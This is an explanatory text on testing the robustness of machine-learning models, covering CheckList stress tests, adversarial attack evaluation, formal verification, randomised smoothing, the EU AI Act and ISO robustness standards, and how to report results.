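Some methods can estimate how often rare failures occur without running millions of trials. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO, 2025) includes them in a draft standard on statistical tests of robustness. One approach samples variants at random, keeps the tenth that came closest to changing the model's answer, makes new variants near those, and repeats. If it takes six rounds to reach a failure, the estimated failure rate is $0.1^6$, or one in a million, from perhaps a few thousand trials. The search can still miss failures far from the variants it kept, and ISO notes that such methods can provide counterexamples but not guarantees.

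### Stress tests for stated requirements

Developers often know in advance what a model must do. A retinopathy grader, for instance, should work on every camera the clinics use. D'Amour and colleagues treat such a requirement as a contract, an explicit statement about the model's behaviour that a test could prove false. They distinguish three kinds of stress test.

A stratified test splits an ordinary test set by a recorded feature, such as a patient's skin type, and compares the model's scores across the groups. A shifted test measures average performance on data that differ from the training data in a specific way. ImageNet-C uses images altered by an algorithm, and ObjectNet uses newly taken photographs. A contrastive test groups each input with altered versions of itself and checks how the model's answers relate.

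The choice between a shifted test and a contrastive test matters because newly correct answers can offset newly wrong ones in a shifted test's average, as they largely did when researchers slightly moved Qwen3-VL-2B's test pictures. A contrastive test counts every changed answer, but it needs a correct rule for how the answers to the original and altered inputs should relate. A careless alteration, such as replacing a technical term with a loose synonym, can make a correct answer look like a failure.

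Contrastive tests resemble metamorphic testing, which software engineers use when they don't know a program's correct output. A tester who doesn't know the sine of 1.234 can still check that a program returns the same sine for 1.234 and $\pi-1.234$. Because metamorphic testing compares outputs with each other, it works on unlabelled data.

*Beyond Accuracy* (Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues, 2020) adapted these ideas to language models in CheckList, a testing method with software to support it. The tester draws up a grid whose rows are abilities the task requires, such as handling negation, names or the order of events, and whose columns are three types of test. Minimum functionality tests are simple examples with known answers. Invariance tests make changes that should not affect the answer, and directional tests make changes that should shift it in a known direction.

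Templates let testers produce many cases with little effort. A tester can write "I {negation} {positive verb} the {thing}" and list ten negations, ten verbs and twenty things, which gives 2,000 sentences such as "I didn't love the food."

### A small suite for a text classifier

Suppose an airline wants to sort messages into positive, neutral and negative. One candidate program adds a point for every positive word on its list, subtracts a point for every negative word, and classifies the message by the total. Another always answers "positive". The table shows five tests of both programs, starting from the message "The crew was great."

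| Message | Requirement | Word counter | Always "positive" |
|---|---|---|---|
| The crew was great. | Positive | Pass | Pass |
| The crew was graet. | Same answer as before | Fail | Pass |
| The crew on the Madrid flight was great. | Same answer as before | Pass | Pass |
| The crew was great. The food was awful. | No more positive than before | Pass | Pass |
| The crew was not great. | Negative | Fail | Fail |

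The word counter fails on the typo because "graet" isn't on its list, and on the last message because it ignores "not". The other program is useless but passes four of the five tests, more than the word counter. It fails only the test where the change should alter the answer, so it would pass every test in a suite made up entirely of typos and place names. Results for each test are therefore more informative than a total.

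Ribeiro and colleagues ran a much larger suite on commercial and research systems. The table gives failure rates for Google's sentiment service and for fine-tuned versions of BERT and the closely related RoBERTa.

| Test | Example | Google | BERT | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear sentiment words | "I despised that aircraft." | 15.0% | 0.0% | 0.2% |
| Typo | "thanks" becomes "thakns" | 10.2% | 5.2% | 3.8% |
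| Different place name | "Cuba" becomes "Canada" | 20.8% | 7.6% | 6.4% |
| Insult added | "You are lame." | 34.6% | 0.0% | 13.2% |
| Negated criticism | "The food is not poor." | 54.2% | 13.2% | 2.6% |
| Negation at the end | "I thought the plane would be awful, but it wasn't." | 90.4% | 84.8% | 7.2% |

These systems date from 2019 and 2020, so the figures illustrate the method rather than the performance of current systems. BERT had scored 92.7% and RoBERTa 94.8% on the usual held-out test, but that difference does not predict the gap in the last row.

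BERT and RoBERTa differed even more on another task, deciding whether two questions mean the same thing, although they scored 91.1% and 91.3% on held-out data. BERT failed every test that paired a question about someone's life before becoming, say, an agent with one about their life afterward, while RoBERTa failed none. RoBERTa was not more robust overall, because it failed 96.8% of the cases that paired a question about whether someone is an adviser with one about whether they used to be one, compared with 61.8% for BERT.

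A template's failure rate doesn't measure how often a model fails in use, because the tester decides how many sentences to build from each template. The requirement must also suit the model. BERT failed 94.6% of the tests on neutral sentences such as "The company is Australian", but its training data had only positive and negative labels, so Ribeiro and colleagues had to count predictions with middling confidence as neutral. Even so, a team responsible for a commercial sentiment model used CheckList and found faults that its own extensive testing had missed.

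### Searching for the worst variation

In an attack-based evaluation, a program searches each input's perturbation set for a version that the model gets wrong. If it finds one, the failure is certain, because anyone can run the model on that version and check. If it finds nothing, either no such version exists or the search was too weak. As Mu and Lim point out, accuracy under attack is therefore only an upper bound on true robust accuracy. They add that this measure may rank models wrongly, since an adversarially trained model was trained on attacks much like the ones in the test.

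Weak searches for harmful input changes have made many defences look sound. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) examined nine defences accepted at a leading machine-learning conference that year and got round seven of them. Obfuscated gradients are a feature of some defences that makes gradient-based attacks fail even though harmful changes still exist.

A defence might round every pixel to one of a few brightness levels before the image reaches the network. A tiny change to a pixel usually leaves the rounded value the same, so the slope of the loss is zero almost everywhere. A search that follows the slope therefore stays where it started, and the measured accuracy is high. An evaluator who ignores the rounding when calculating the slope may quickly find a harmful change.

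Some results suggest that the search has failed. If the evaluator allows unlimited changes, accuracy should fall to zero, because the search could replace the whole picture with a different one. A long search shouldn't do worse than a single step, and random changes shouldn't succeed where a directed search fails. Combining different kinds of attack also helps. AutoAttack, for example, includes one that doesn't use the gradient. Even a careful search may miss changes that a later attack would find.

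With text, a program can sometimes try every variation. A 50-character message has only 49 pairs of neighbouring characters to swap. If the model gets all 49 versions right, it is proven stable against this kind of typo in this message. The approach soon becomes impractical, because a message with ten replaceable words and five synonyms for each has $6^{10}$ versions, or about 60 million.

### Formal verification

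An image has too many variations to try one by one, so verification programs analyze all of them together. For an input $x'$, let $m(x')$ be the score of the correct class minus the highest score of any other class. The program has to show that $m(x')>0$ for every $x'$ in the perturbation set.

A tiny network with one input is enough to illustrate the usual method. Suppose $x$ can be anything from $-1$ to $1$, and

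$$h_1=\max(0,x),\qquad h_2=\max(0,-x),\qquad m=1.5-h_1-h_2 .$$

The program first works out the range of each number. Both $h_1$ and $h_2$ lie between 0 and 1, so $m$ is at least $1.5-1-1=-0.5$. Because this lower limit is negative, it doesn't prove that the answer is safe. But $m$ could only be that low if $h_1$ and $h_2$ both equaled 1, which is impossible. If the program splits the problem at $x=0$, one of the two is zero in each half, so $m$ is at least 0.5 and the answer is safe.

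The difficulty is that each internal unit that could be either zero or positive may double the number of cases, so 40 such units could produce more than a trillion. Exact methods continue until they have an answer, while conservative methods stop early and may fail to certify a stable input. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) reported that exact methods had not worked on networks with more than about 100,000 internal values.

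Verification programs have improved, and their developers compare them in a yearly competition. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) describe its rules in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*. For each combination of network and requirement, a program has to prove the requirement or find a counterexample within a time limit. A correct result earns 10 points and an incorrect one loses 150. The winner, α,β-CROWN, combines the two steps in the example, calculating ranges and splitting cases, and runs them on graphics processors. The benchmarks now include vision transformers and the image network VGG-16, but Ladner and colleagues still call verification an open problem.

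Many verification methods assume exact arithmetic, but computers round numbers, which weakens the proofs. In earlier competitions, the organisers allowed a small tolerance when they checked counterexamples. As a result, one program could prove that a network was safe while another produced a counterexample that only just broke the requirement, and both could count as correct. The 2026 rules require a counterexample to meet the original conditions exactly before it can overturn another program's proof. Very close cases may still give different results on another computer, so a proof about the mathematical network doesn't fully cover the software that people run.

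Attacks give an upper bound on a network's robust accuracy, and proofs give a lower bound. If a network is 60% accurate under the strongest available attack and a verifier certifies 35% of the images, its robust accuracy is between 35% and 60%. The remaining 25% of images withstood the attack, but the verifier could not certify them. Mu and Lim report that this gap is often substantial.

### Randomised smoothing

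Randomised smoothing avoids analysing the network's internal structure. It turns any classifier $f$ into a new classifier $g$, which returns the class that $f$ chooses most often when a computer adds random noise to the input:

$$g(x)=\arg\max_c\;\Pr\big[f(x+\varepsilon)=c\big],\qquad \varepsilon\sim\mathcal N(0,\sigma^2I)$$

Suppose $f$ picks the most common class with probability at least $p_A$ and every other class with probability at most $p_B$. Cohen and colleagues proved that $g$ keeps its answer under every change to $x$ whose straight-line length is less than

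$$R=\frac{\sigma}{2}\Big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-\Phi^{-1}(p_B)\Big),$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. With noise of $\sigma=0.5$ and $p_A=0.99$, no other class can have a probability above 0.01. Since $\Phi^{-1}(0.99)\approx 2.33$ and $\Phi^{-1}(0.01)\approx-2.33$, the certified radius is about 1.16.

The proof identifies the worst case, which is a linear classifier whose boundary is perpendicular to the change. For a change of length $r$, the probability of the top class under that classifier falls from $p_A$ to $\Phi(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-r/\sigma)$. In the example, this is 91% when $r=0.5$, 63% when $r=1$ and 50% at the certified radius. Every other classifier with the same $p_A$ does at least as well, however complicated it is.

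Nobody can calculate $p_A$ exactly for a neural network, so the computer estimates it from many noisy copies of the input. If the network assigns all 3,000 copies to the same class, $p_A$ is at least about 99.9% with 95% confidence, and the radius is about 1.55. If it did the same with 300,000 copies, the radius would increase only to 2.13.

Random trials let us bound the worst case for $g$, even though they give no information about the worst case for $f$. The answer of $g$ depends on an average over the noise, and a small change to the input can shift that average only a little. The law of robustness measures this sensitivity by the Lipschitz constant, which is at most $1/\sigma$ for $\Phi^{-1}$ of the smoothed probability.

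The table gives Cohen and colleagues' ImageNet results. Certified accuracy is the share of test images that $g$ classifies correctly and provably still classifies correctly after any change within the radius.

| Noise $\sigma$ | Accuracy of $g$ on unmodified images | Certified radius | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 67% | 0.5 | 49% |
| 0.50 | 57% | 1.0 | 37% |
| 0.50 | 57% | 2.0 | 19% |
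| 1.00 | 44% | 3.0 | 12% |

An ordinary ResNet-50 classifies about 76% of these images correctly. More noise allows a larger radius but hides more of the picture, which lowers accuracy. The guarantee also applies only to $g$, so the deployed system has to run the network on many noisy copies of each image.

A radius of 1 allows one pixel value to go from black to white, or a thousand values to change by 8 levels out of 255. Brightening all 150,528 values of an ImageNet-sized picture by one level is a change of length $\sqrt{150{,}528}/255$, or about 1.52, so a certificate with a radius of 1.16 doesn't cover it, even though no one could see the difference. The certificate also doesn't cover most rotations or shifts of the picture by a pixel or two. *An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification* (2022) describes attempts to certify regions of other shapes, as well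 as several negative results about the method.

A certificate covers only one input and a fixed set of changes to it, whichever method produces it, so a certificate for a test photograph doesn't extend to a patient's photograph taken next week. It also guarantees that the model's answer stays the same across those changes, which is a fault if some of them change the correct answer, as happened with the edited handwritten digits.

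### The EU AI Act and the ISO standards

For some systems, robustness is also a legal requirement. Article 15 of the European Union's AI Act of 2024 requires high-risk AI systems to achieve an "appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity" throughout their lifecycle. These include AI in medical devices and systems that decide on university admissions or credit. The requirement was originally to start in August 2026 for most high-risk systems and in August 2027 for those in regulated products such as medical devices. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to December 2027 and August 2028 at the latest.

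*Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) shows that the Act divides the subject differently from researchers. Its robustness provision covers accidental errors, faults and inconsistencies, while its cybersecurity provision covers deliberate attacks, including adversarial examples. A photograph blurred by accident and one altered by an attacker therefore fall under different paragraphs of the Act, even if the model fails on both because of the same weakness.

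The required level of robustness is also unclear. One paragraph requires an "appropriate" level, and another requires systems to be "as resilient as possible" to accidental faults. Nolte and colleagues read the second phrase as defining the first, subject to the system's purpose and the state of the art. The wording on attacks is slightly weaker, perhaps because a provider has less control over attackers than over its own errors. They note that the Act regulates whole systems rather than models, so a backup plan can count towards robustness.

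*Lost in Vagueness* (Tamponi, Prunkl and colleagues, November 2025) criticises the Act for leaving both robustness and its assessment underspecified. The Act gives no metrics or acceptable limits and relies on technical standards to supply them. A provider that follows an officially recognised standard is presumed to comply with the law. European standards bodies were due to finish the standards in April 2025, but by November they expected to need until early 2026.

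The main international standards on robustness are the ISO/IEC 24029 series on neural networks. Part 1 gives an overview of statistical, formal and empirical methods, and Part 2 covers formal methods. When Tamponi and colleagues wrote, only Part 1 had become a European standard, and they considered it too general to guide providers.

A draft of Part 3, on statistical methods, followed in December 2025. It defines robustness as maintaining performance "under any circumstances", which no system could do, but its procedures are more specific. Before testing, the developer has to document where the system will operate and which changes it should withstand, and set a threshold. The system counts as robust to those changes if its loss of performance, or its failure rate on tests like CheckList's, stays below the threshold. The draft also requires tests of meaningful combinations of changes, and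 further assessments if a different type of computer or numerical precision could affect the results.

This answers part of the criticism, because a developer who sets the threshold in advance can't choose one to fit the results. But the draft leaves the threshold to the developer, who could allow a loss of 20 points, measure 19 and call the system robust. The draft also suggests that low uncertainty in a model's predictions indicates robustness, which is doubtful, since a network that relies on the background can be confident and wrong.

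Tamponi and colleagues want more specific standards for each field, with a list of relevant changes and a regularly updated collection of good tests. They compare two medical image classifiers to explain why. Researchers tested a kidney cancer classifier against deliberate attacks, and tested a tuberculosis classifier by training it on Chinese X-rays and then using it on American ones. A single limit is unlikely to suit both. One objection is that detailed standards take years to agree on and can soon be out of date, which is why Tamponi and colleagues would keep the tests in a collection that is easier to revise.

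### What to report beside the average

Pan, Hong and Xie (2026) argue in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* that average accuracy measures what a system is capable of, not how dependable it is. The table sketches a fuller report for an imaginary retinal grader, with limits its developer set before testing.

| Result | Limit | Measured |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on all photographs, counting rejected ones as errors | At least 90% | 92% |
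| Lowest accuracy on any camera in use | At least 88% | 89% |
| Average loss of accuracy under slight blur | At most 2 points | 1 point |
| Photographs graded correctly at all ten levels of slight blur | At least 85% | 78% |
| Added signs of disease that change the grade as they should | At least 95% | 96% |

The grader meets every limit except the fourth. Its average loss under blur is small, but more than a fifth of the photographs get a wrong grade at one or more levels of blur. Pan and colleagues recommend reporting this kind of all-or-nothing success rate for repeated runs of the same task too. With a language model, repeating the unchanged prompt also shows how much of the apparent effect of rewording is due to chance.

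Reports should give the number of variants with any such figure, because it is easier to succeed on all of ten variants than on all of a hundred. For a result under attack, they should state the size of the permitted changes and the search method, and for a certified result, the radius. If retraining with a new random seed changes the stress-test results, the developer should report the spread as well as the result for the chosen model.

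Errors also differ in how much harm they do. Pan and colleagues suggest multiplying the probability of a violation by its average severity. Suppose one system fails in 1% of cases with a severity of 1, and another in 0.1% of cases with a severity of 100. The second fails less often, but its expected harm is ten times as high (0.1 against 0.01). When a few failures are catastrophic, this average can still mislead, so the developer should list the worst failures separately.

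A test report should name the exact version of the system and the conditions in which the results hold. Pan and colleagues recommend retesting the affected parts whenever the model, a prompt or a connected tool changes, because the earlier results may no longer apply.
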